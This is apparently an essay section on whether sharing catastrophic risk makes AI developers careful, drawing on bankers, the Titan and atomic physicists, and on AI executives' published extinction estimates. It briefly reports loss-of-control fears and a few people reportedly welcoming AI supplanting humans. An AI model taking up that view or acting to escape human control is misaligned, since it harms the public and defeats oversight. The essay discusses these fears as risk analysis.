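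Theory also suggests that shared danger deters racing less than private danger does. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models AI laboratories that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan finds that greater shared danger can even encourage racing.

But a shared danger also gives each side a reason to want the other to be careful. In the private version, a player loses nothing when a rival has a setback, so the two have less reason to seek a truce. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment shared the danger, and they usually managed to cooperate when they knew the threshold. An experiment that combined a race with a shared setback, and let the players talk, would be a better test of whether developers could stop together.

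### What small sums can show

The main problem with the AI race experiment is that the worst outcome was only slightly worse than losing. The prize was £2. A winner who suffered a setback ended with nothing, while a loser typically ended with about 5 to 17 points, or 11 to 33 pence. The players were in the position of a developer who thinks defeat is nearly as bad as death and therefore has good reason to take risks. A developer who thinks death is far worse than defeat might behave quite differently. Larger payments might have made people more careful, but multiplying them all by a thousand would not show how such a developer would behave.

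Players also risked only money that the researchers had just given or promised them, so those who lost it left about as well off as they arrived. Barrett and Dannenberg, for example, set aside €20 for each student so that nobody would lose their own money.

Players in these experiments can learn from failure and try again, whereas AI companies can learn from accidents that people survive but not from extinction. Anna Dreber, a Harvard researcher who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn from playing again. Barrett and Dannenberg gave their students five practice rounds first.

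These experiments show that people who understand a danger may still risk it because of what their rivals do, or because each person's sacrifice mainly benefits others. They provide little evidence of how strongly the prospect of dying would deter people. Cases where people actually risked their lives are more useful for that.

### Volunteers and executives

The players in the AI race were 28 years old on average, and the session took about 20 minutes. Barrett and Dannenberg list 20 comparable experiments, all but one of which used students. AI executives are richer and older, have advisers, and spend years on their decisions. They have also reached the top of a competitive industry, which may select for people who enjoy risk or hate losing.

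A greater taste for risk might matter less than expected. Risk attitudes did not predict behaviour in the AI race experiment, and Barrett and Dannenberg found the same among their students, most of whom disliked risk. But a single choice between small gambles is a crude measure of risk attitudes, and neither experiment measured how much people hate losing to a particular rival, which may drive some founders.

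*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human players with language models, testing seven in the same AI race with two to five players. The models followed no common strategy, and adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often they chose Unsafe. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs, and relabeling the two choices could change how they played. The paper does not offer the models as substitutes for people, and nothing in its results suggests that they would be good substitutes for executives.

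Executives also know who their rivals are and can talk to them. The players in the experimental AI race could not communicate, so the experiment may underestimate how often real competitors would manage to hold back together. But executives, unlike the players, are not shown the exact risk they are running, which makes it easier for them to believe that the risk is small.

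## People in other fields who shared the risks they created

The players in the AI race experiment could lose only a couple of pounds. Bankers, inventors and heads of government have risked fortunes or lives on their decisions, so their conduct is a better test of the claim that bearing a risk makes people careful. The most systematic evidence comes from the banking crisis of 2008, where researchers could compare many people with different amounts to lose.

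### Bank chiefs who owned their banks' shares

After the 2008 financial crisis, many commentators blamed the way banks paid their chief executives, who supposedly kept the gains from risky bets and left the losses to others. If that was the problem, banks whose chief executives owned more of the bank's shares should have done better. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested this on 95 American banks, comparing each chief executive's holdings in the bank at the end of 2006 with the bank's performance from July 2007 to December 2008.

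The chief executives had a lot of their own money at risk. Their median stake in shares and options was $35.6 million, and the typical stake was about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne had more than $1 billion in Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld had over $900 million in Lehman Brothers, both of which collapsed in 2008.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse. They measured the stake by how much the chief executive gained when the share price rose by 1%. A bank whose chief had nearly five times as much at stake as another's returned about 10 percentage points less to its shareholders, after allowing for size and some other differences. The result held when they left out the investment banks. The percentage of the bank that the chief owned mostly made no significant difference, and neither did cash bonuses or share options.

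More than three-quarters of the bank chief executives reported selling none of their shares during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had bought protection against a fall in the price. The average loss on shares was $31 million and the median was $5 million. The researchers think the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders and for themselves, and did not see the crash coming.

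The study does not prove that a large stake makes people careless. A chief executive who is unusually confident in the bank will probably keep more of its shares and also take more risks, so both may result from confidence. But the study also does not support the idea that a stake protects against a danger its owner does not expect.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the opposing view, that pay schemes led bank executives to take excessive risks for their own benefit. In support of this view, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann estimated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. Executives who had already taken out that much could afford to lose the rest. Shareholders also bear only part of a bank's losses, because of deposit insurance and government rescues, so a chief executive who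 gains and loses alongside them may still profit from risks that are bad for everyone else.

An AI executive who expects extinction has a much stronger reason to be careful than the bankers had, because savings cannot protect anyone from it. An executive who does not expect extinction is in much the same position as the bankers were.

### What bankers did with their own houses

The bank chiefs' shares were tied up with their jobs, since a chief executive who sells stock alarms investors. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked at personal property purchases, which had little to do with work. It used them to test whether the people who packaged mortgages into securities, or invested in those securities, knew that house prices were about to crash. Someone who knew would at least have avoided buying more property for themselves.

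The researchers picked 400 middle managers from the 2006 attendance list of the industry's main conference. They compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not work on property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also had large bonuses to spend, and the lawyers matched the managers in age and location. The researchers used public records to find which homes each person had bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

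The first two rows of the table are averages of the yearly figures for the boom years, 2004 to 2006. The last row compares each group's trades from 2000 to 2010 with simply keeping the homes they had at the start.

| | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought another home or moved to a dearer one, per 100 homeowners a year | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, per 100 homeowners a year | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
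| Effect of trading on total return | −3.8% | −2.0% | −2.0% |

The managers therefore bought more when they should have been selling. Many of the differences are too small to be statistically reliable on their own, but the managers clearly bought more than the analysts in 2005 and clearly had a worse trading record. The managers were even keener to buy in Southern California, where the boom was much bigger than in New York. Outsiders most suspected the managers who sold mortgage securities of knowing that the securities were bad, but these managers did worse with their own homes than the managers who bought the securities.

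Cheng and colleagues also looked for signs that the managers knew about the danger but bought anyway. The managers did not buy more modestly for their incomes than the other groups, and they sold many of their boom-time homes soon afterwards, often after losing their jobs. This makes it less likely that they were knowingly buying a luxury to enjoy while the bonuses lasted. They also borrowed about the same share of the price as the other groups and did not favour states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulter's other assets, as they might have done if they had planned to leave the losses to their lenders.

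An early draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) reported that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. So not everyone shared the managers' ignorance, although the crash may still have been very hard to predict.

This study is a good model for using private choices to test what people believe. A house is a large part of most people's wealth, so the managers had a strong reason to choose well, and no employer paid them to buy one. The comparison groups help separate what the managers believed from what they wanted, because people with similar jobs and incomes probably have similar tastes. The records also showed who did nothing, which matters when the wise choice is not to buy.

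The researchers could not see whether a manager had bet against housing in some other way. They also tested only whether managers expected a general crash, and someone can know that particular loans are bad while expecting house prices in general to keep rising. Lawsuits later turned up emails in which people in the business called their own products garbage. A homeowner who expects a crash can sell, but no private purchase protects anyone from extinction, so a similar test of AI developers would have to use choices that reveal their beliefs less directly.

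### Inventors and their own inventions

The evidence on physical danger is mostly individual stories. *If Anyone Builds It* tells several to show that enthusiastic engineers quite often hurt themselves, "either through recklessness or delusion or both". Some of the people in these stories denied the danger, some accepted it and others misjudged it.

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking. By early 1923 he had lead poisoning, and he went to Florida to recover. In October 1924, after five workers making the compound at a New Jersey refinery had died, Midgley washed his hands in it in front of reporters and breathed its fumes for about a minute. He told the reporters he could do so every day without harm.

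If Anyone Builds It counts Midgley among those who deluded themselves. That may be too kind, because he knew from his own illness that the compound was dangerous to handle, yet he denied the danger to reporters. He may have believed that the small amounts in exhaust fumes were harmless. But the fumes slightly harmed millions of people, especially children, and he bore hardly any of that harm. He could protect his health by staying out of the laboratory while the fuel went on sale.

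Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, had built a rocket car, a rocket train and a rocket plane by 1929. The next year one of his experimental engines exploded and killed him. He can hardly have thought such machines were safe, and he seems to have accepted the danger because he wanted to reach the moon and Mars. Other people survived to learn from his death, and his apprentice later developed better safety precautions. Whether Valier was reckless depends on whether he could easily have taken those precautions in 1930 or whether it took the explosion to show what was needed.

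The statistician Ronald Fisher disputed the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and was a smoker himself. Unlike a tobacco executive who avoids his own product, he acted as if he meant what he said. But he also enjoyed tobacco, which gave him a motive to find the evidence weak. He died of colon cancer, which *If Anyone Builds It* says is 39% more common in long-term smokers. On that figure, the chance that smoking caused his cancer is a bit more than one in four.

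### The Titan

In June 2023 the Titan, a small submarine built to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, imploded more than 3,300 metres down, killing all five people on board. Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, the company that built and ran the Titan, was piloting it and so took the same risk as his passengers.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the disaster preventable and blames mainly OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice. The hull was a carbon fibre tube glued to titanium ends, and the company never had anyone work out how many dives it could survive. No outside body had certified the vessel. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that Rush had been warned repeatedly that the vessel was dangerous. Senior staff lost their jobs,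 and the threat of dismissal discouraged others from raising safety concerns.

OceanGate had fitted the Titan submersible with sensors to warn of hull damage, but the NTSB (2025), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the company analysed the data badly. The Coast Guard adds in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) that OceanGate should have acted on the readings from the 2022 expedition but did not. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports that the company, short of money, then stored the vessel outdoors through a Canadian winter, which weakened the hull further.

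Rush publicly denied the danger, telling people that the Titan was practically indestructible. He kept diving in it himself, so he probably believed much of what he said and badly misjudged the hull. But even if he was sincere, it is hard to see how he could justify ignoring the sensors. Suppose he thought there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the hull was about to fail, and that a proper look at the data would reveal the problem. If he valued his life at the $10 million that American regulators use, the check was worth $10,000 to him, enough to pay for several days of an engineer's time. Skipping it would have made sense only if he was far more confident than anyone could reasonably be about a new kind of hull.

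A person can fully share a risk and still refuse to find out how large it is. Each dive Rush survived may have made him more confident while weakening the hull. Passengers may also have been reassured by his presence, thinking he would not get in if the submersible were unsafe. This is the personal-risk argument used as reassurance, and it was wrong on the dive that killed Rush and four others.

### Setting fire to the air

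The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a danger that would have killed everyone, themselves included. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough energy to sustain itself, the reaction would spread around the Earth. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen.

A nuclear fire could spread through the atmosphere only if the burning gas gained energy faster than it lost it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They deliberately made assumptions that favoured a runaway fire and still found that the losses exceeded the gains. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce. Even so, they recommended further work because the argument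 was complicated and had little experimental support.

According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly below that. The physicist Hans Bethe disputed the story, saying that no such probability was ever calculated and that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. The threshold may therefore be a misunderstanding or a mistake in Compton's memory.

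If Compton did set the three-in-a-million limit, he was far stricter than self-interest required, since a healthy middle-aged person runs that risk of dying in about seven hours of ordinary life. The 10% chance of catastrophe that some AI leaders give is more than 30,000 times higher. Compton wrote in his memoirs that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, so he thought losing the race was less bad than extinction.

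When the physicists saw a danger to everyone, they took the precaution of calculating the risk. This occupied a few people for a while and did not delay the bomb. Nobody knows what they would have done if the result had been more worrying. Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had thought that one of the ingredients would hardly react.

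Just before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AI leaders who talk lightly about extinction may not feel what they say, but Fermi's joke shows that people can talk lightly about a danger for other reasons. However, Fermi had good reason to think the danger had been ruled out, unlike someone who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

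### Kennedy's odds

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded the missiles' removal. His adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote in a 1965 biography that Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and one in two. The figure comes from a loyal aide writing after the event, and it covers any war with the Soviet Union, including a non-nuclear one. Still, such a war could easily have killed Kennedy and his family.

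People rarely conclude from the blockade that Kennedy did not believe in the danger. They accept that he thought giving way would also be terrible, and they can see that he tried hard to reduce the risk. Though the risk he took was enormous, he does not seem to have been reckless. He chose the blockade over the air strike that several advisers wanted, and he held off retaliating when a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. He also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

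An AI executive who thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster could make a similar defence, but it would be convincing only if they showed the same effort to reduce the danger and to find terms the rival could accept. Kennedy's problem was easier in one respect, because only one other person, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, had to agree.

Kennedy could not take precautions against dangers he didn't know about. The Soviets already had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, and at least one of the submarines the American navy was harassing carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to live, but their survival depended partly on luck and on the restraint of junior officers.

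### A pause that held

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, one of the pioneers, planned to insert genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Laboratory workers would have been among the first people at risk.

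In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that might make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and experiments using DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the most dangerous experiments should stay off limits but that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

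Several things made this possible. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so researchers could carry on with other work. They knew what had to happen before it ended. Most relied on public money, and a scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results, so they had little to gain from cheating. Companies had not yet built businesses on the technique. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that such a meeting had been easier when most of the scientists involved worked for public institutions.

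The biologists paused their work without knowing whether the danger was real, and it turned out to be much smaller than they had feared. James Watson, another signatory, came to regret the pause. But a precaution can be sensible even if the danger proves imaginary, and a few months' delay was a small sacrifice while nobody knew how serious the danger was.

In a similar case in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of normal molecules and might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards such a cell and had given it up. The technology was probably at least a decade away, so she and her colleagues were not giving up imminent profits.

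AI companies have far more to lose from a pause than the biologists had, and they compete directly for customers and investors. The closest equivalent to the biologists' pause would be a short halt to a few dangerous kinds of training, with agreed conditions for ending it and a regulator or funder able to punish companies that break it.

### Careful people leave no story

Famous deaths are a poor guide to how often people who share the risks they create are careless. Suppose 1,000 inventors work on dangerous machines. 950 are careful and have a 0.1% chance of dying, while 50 are careless and have a 10% chance. On average, about one careful inventor and five careless ones will die. A historian who studied only the deaths would find that more than 80% of the victims had been careless, although only 5% of all the inventors were.

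The Titan submersible shows the same problem. The U.S. Coast Guard notes that the usual rules for deep-sea diving had helped give commercial submersibles a strong safety record. The pilots of those vessels share the danger, as the Titan's pilot did, but most of them are little known outside the trade because nothing went wrong on their dives.

For shared catastrophes, the selection effect is reversed. If the air had caught fire in 1945, or if Kennedy and Khrushchev had blundered into a full nuclear war, few or no historians would be left to describe it. The surviving records therefore make people who faced such dangers look wiser or luckier than they may have been.

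Good safety does not always depend on engineers being in personal danger. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. They do so mainly because of professional standards, inspections and the law. OceanGate avoided those kinds of outside checks.

### Which premise each case tests

The personal-risk argument needs several things to be true of a developer, and each group of cases bears on a different one.

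| Cases | What they test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bank chiefs and securitisation managers | Whether people see the danger they share | Most apparently did not |
| Midgley | Whether the maker shares the danger to the public | He could avoid most of it |
| Valier | Whether people value survival above success | He seems to have accepted a high risk |
| Rush | Whether people see the danger, and act sensibly on their own estimates | He misjudged the hull and ignored cheap checks |
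| Kennedy | Whether people value survival above what they would lose by backing down | He accepted a high risk but worked to reduce it |
| Atomic physicists and biologists | Whether people who fear a danger take worthwhile precautions | They did, at a modest cost |

The cases of the bankers and Rush give little reason to expect that self-interest will make AI developers notice a danger. The cases of the physicists and biologists give more reason to expect that people who have already noticed a danger will act on it, provided the precaution is easy. A developer who publicly gives a 10% or 25% chance of catastrophe claims to have noticed one. If that is true, these cases suggest that the developer should at least be taking the easy precautions, even if competition makes it hard to do more.

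None of these people did quite what the AI executives are doing. Kennedy faced one-in-three odds of war for thirteen days and wanted above all to end the crisis. The executives have warned about AI for years while building it and growing rich from it.

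## What developers say and what they do with their own lives and money

Public records showed which bankers were still buying houses in 2006. The evidence on AI executives is mainly what they have said, in more than a decade of blog posts, interviews and testimony, about whether their work might kill everyone. Outsiders know much less about their private lives, though a few people have given up money, or offered to, because of the danger.

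### What the leaders have said

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That summer he said AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The campaign group ControlAI includes both remarks in *AI Industry Leaders*, its collection of dated quotations.

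Altman's tone has varied since then. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and that May he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By November he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". Obsolete notes that his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" named only job market upheaval as a drawback. When an interviewer asked him in October 2025 whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence, he answered "Yes". His advice to lawmakers also changed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), he asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023 but told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

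Dario Amodei's statements have been steadier. In 2017, while still at OpenAI, he said he could see no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and a few months later he wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. His estimate has barely changed even though he says the danger is closer, which suggests that it reflects a general level of worry more than a calculation.

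Elon Musk told Senator Ted Cruz in March 2025 that the chance of robots annihilating humanity within five to ten years was "20% likely, maybe 10%". If Anyone Builds It quotes him saying in mid-2025 that AI would most likely turn out well, but that he had partly reconciled himself to the alternative: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." If he meant it, he gets something from superintelligence even when it goes wrong, so he should accept more danger than someone who only wants to live. He may have been joking. He also said that he had moved slowly on AI for years because he didn't want to "make Terminator real".

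Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 statement too. Later that year he compared the risks of AI to climate change and said the world must not repeat the same delay, and in February 2025 he called it "insane" to claim there was nothing to worry about. He tends not to give a number, but Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, gave one in 2011, which is the oldest estimate in the table below. Two of the other estimates come from interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research held with current and former laboratory staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes these interviews.

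| Who | When | Estimate | Chance of what | Within what time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | A year of roughly human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2025 | 10–20% | Annihilation of humanity | 5–10 years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 2026 | Over 10% | AI killing all humans | 10 years |
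| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | Not stated |

People quote Amodei's figure most, but it is the vaguest, since he could survive many of the disasters it covers. Legg's estimate is tied to a specific event, the arrival of AGI. In January 2025 he said his old forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 still seemed about right. If he also stood by his old estimate of the danger, he would put the chance of extinction by about 2029 at 2.5% to 25%.

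### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post described his colleagues' beliefs as well as his own. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes replies from two senior people at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave his own estimate as ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for giving a superintelligence the right goals. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reports that Marks was writing in a personal capacity.

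None of them thought that the models available at the time could kill everyone. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Hubinger called the present risk low and said he feared a superintelligence that would arise when AI improved itself. But they did not think superintelligence was far off. In IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon describes a consensus among his Anthropic colleagues that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity".

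People at OpenAI made similar statements. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit that week, wrote that without better methods he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that "most people could die".

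Hubinger's estimate is unusually useful because it is for a specific outcome within a specific period. A healthy person in their forties has roughly a 4% chance of dying within ten years. Anyone of that age who accepts Hubinger's estimate must think AI is more than twice as likely to kill them in that time as all accidents and diseases combined. If Marks is right, some people senior to him think the danger is even greater.

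### Who expects danger and who expects only power

Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" is too broad. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian report of BBC interviews, describes people who have worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and doubt the warnings. Some answered the BBC with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former colleague of Coxon's at OpenAI thought his fears were exaggerated because he gave so little detail. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that led to people's deaths.

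Some of the industry's most powerful figures also disagree. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train frontier models, has called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense", according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. Yet he announced in the same month that AGI had arrived. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that AI might be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Yann LeCun is among the most vocal in accusing AI companies of spreading fear to shape regulation. All three may be wrong about the danger, but their work on AI is consistent with their stated views.

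A few people expect danger but mind it less than most of us would. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly sees superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution and considers efforts to prevent human extinction sentimental. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has interviewed people in Silicon Valley off the record, told Qureshi about someone who worried more that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. She doesn't think this view is common in the labs.

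In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because if the danger really was high, all of humanity would unite to deal with it. This is the reassuring form of the personal-risk argument. Pichai can keep building because he expects fear to make people act in time, but if other executives are reassured by the same expectation, few of them will be frightened enough to act.

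Silence about risk is harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that the leaders of the Chinese company DeepSeek did not discuss extreme risks. But its chief executive rarely speaks in public, and Beijing had reportedly told the company not to talk to the media without approval.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

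Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that critics think executives issue the warnings to advertise how capable their products are, to present themselves as the best people to look after them, or to bring about rules that favour the leading companies. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball similarly calls the extinction story one that the AI industry itself has imposed.

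The timing of some statements supports the charge that they are marketing. Axios reports that many people read Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" because it came weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people were right to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is real, suspect that in 2015 an ambitious founder could raise tens of millions of dollars by describing AI as a threat to the world to funders who believed it was one.

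But the fear is older than the products. Altman's blog post came almost eight years before ChatGPT. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that Yudkowsky has published papers on the danger since at least 2008, when nobody had a chatbot to sell. Goedecke, a software engineer, finds the extinction scenarios too silly to believe, but still thinks that people who have stated the same belief for two decades should be taken as sincere. Like Krueger's point about the age of the worry, this is stronger evidence that the movement is sincere than that any particular executive is.

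People with little to gain say the same things. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, wrote that "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

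If fear sold AI, one would also expect the biggest sellers to spread it. When Obsolete surveyed the public statements of technology chiefs in late 2024, Musk was the only current head of a technology giant who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos had called it "overhyped". Zuckerberg reportedly arranged a meeting with Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he worried that lawmakers would come to see companies like Facebook as dangerous. But a young laboratory has different needs from a company like Microsoft, which sells software to office customers who want reassurance. The laboratory has to attract investors and idealistic researchers, who may like to hear that history depends on them. So the giants' denials show that fear is usually bad for business, but it could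 still have helped OpenAI in 2015.

Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a 2024 California bill that would have set binding safety rules, which fits poorly with the theory that companies want regulation to keep out competitors. Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress also doesn't fit neatly with the charge that their warnings are marketing. *If Anyone Builds It* criticizes him for listing privacy, disinformation and economic disruption among his concerns but leaving out the threat to human existence, which he had written about in 2015. The omission is a reason to distrust him, but it means he played down the danger in front of one of his largest audiences.

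A better test is to compare what executives say in public with what they say in private. If the warnings are marketing, executives should sound more frightened in public. Coxon claims the reverse, that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit their fear privately. An employee of a leading company, who had discussed the subject with nearly everyone relevant in very private settings, told Obsolete's author something similar. These accounts are hard to check, but Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some private messages public. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. The email is imperfect evidence, because Musk was rich and worried about AI, and Altman was about to propose a joint project to him.

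Marketing may explain when some warnings appear and how dramatic they sound, but it is a poor explanation for why so many people in the laboratories believe them.

### Words without the mood

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the executives may be neither lying nor fully convinced. What people say aloud, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect to happen to them can differ.

One cause is habituation. People who regularly trade p(doom) figures stop thinking of them as risks to their own children. *If Anyone Builds It* compares them to anaesthetists, who from the 1950s lost between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, a rate that improved little for more than two decades. The anaesthetists didn't want their patients to die and had plenty of information, but they had grown used to the death rate. Their record looked good next to that of surgeons, so they treated each death as a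 sad accident. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards, and the death rate eventually fell to about a hundredth of its former level.

Optimism is another cause. Founders are especially prone to it, because people who expect a project to fail seldom start a company to attempt it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge and says the chance of any obstacle is at most 20%. To them, the contractor sounds like someone who can't deny the risk but doesn't want to worry people. They interpret AI leaders' estimates the same way and think the true danger is much higher.

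Yudkowsky and Soares are persuaded most by the developers' tone. They borrow the economist Bryan Caplan's term "missing mood" for a statement made without the feelings that should accompany it. After giving his estimate of 10–25% in 2023, Amodei remarked that this left a 75–90% chance that "everything goes fine!" Altman followed a remark about the end of the world with one about great companies. Yudkowsky and Soares find no grief in such remarks and no desperate wish to prevent the outcome described. They guess that some of the speakers wanted to seem both visionary and unworried to their friends.

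It is hard to say what would prove this account wrong. If an executive sounds calm, a cynic can say he does not feel the danger, and if he sounds terrified, the cynic can say he is acting. Fermi's joke about igniting the atmosphere shows that tone can't settle the matter, so the account needs to predict something about behaviour.

If developers believe their risk estimates without feeling the danger, a vivid event should change what they do even if it doesn't change their estimates. Someone who held a 20% estimate only in the abstract might well need a frightening incident before taking easy precautions, while someone who already felt the danger should not. People who feel the danger should also take more of the precautions that don't put them at a competitive disadvantage. If frightened and unfrightened teams were equally careless about those precautions, unfelt belief would not explain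 their carelessness.

Coxon's account of OpenAI is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, but his account of Anthropic is different. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he said, people understood the stakes well but thought that nobody else would act responsibly. He told the BBC that AI workers "keep this in their head on a daily basis" while they work. If that is accurate, the race explains Anthropic's behavior better than a missing mood does. But he had been at the company for only four months, so the colleagues he met may not have been representative. Yudkowsky and Soares are also mostly guessing about the founders' state of mind in 2015, before anyone had seen a computer hold a conversation, and the same people may feel differently now.

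### Giving up shares

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns a stake in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he attacked it in the same post, which is unlikely to have helped its value.

The sacrifice seems real. Shares would be worthless if humanity died out, so they are worth a little less to someone who fears extinction. But a person who put that risk at 25% would still be giving up three-quarters of the shares' value, and would only have had to wait two months.

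Fear for his own life does not explain why Coxon resigned, because one researcher's departure barely changes the risk to that researcher. A selfish man who believed every word of Coxon's post would have stayed until he owned the shares. Conscience and a belief that the danger was serious are likelier motives, though he could also have wanted attention or disliked the job. The resignation is fairly good evidence that Coxon believes what he wrote, but very weak evidence that fear of death changes what people in the industry do.

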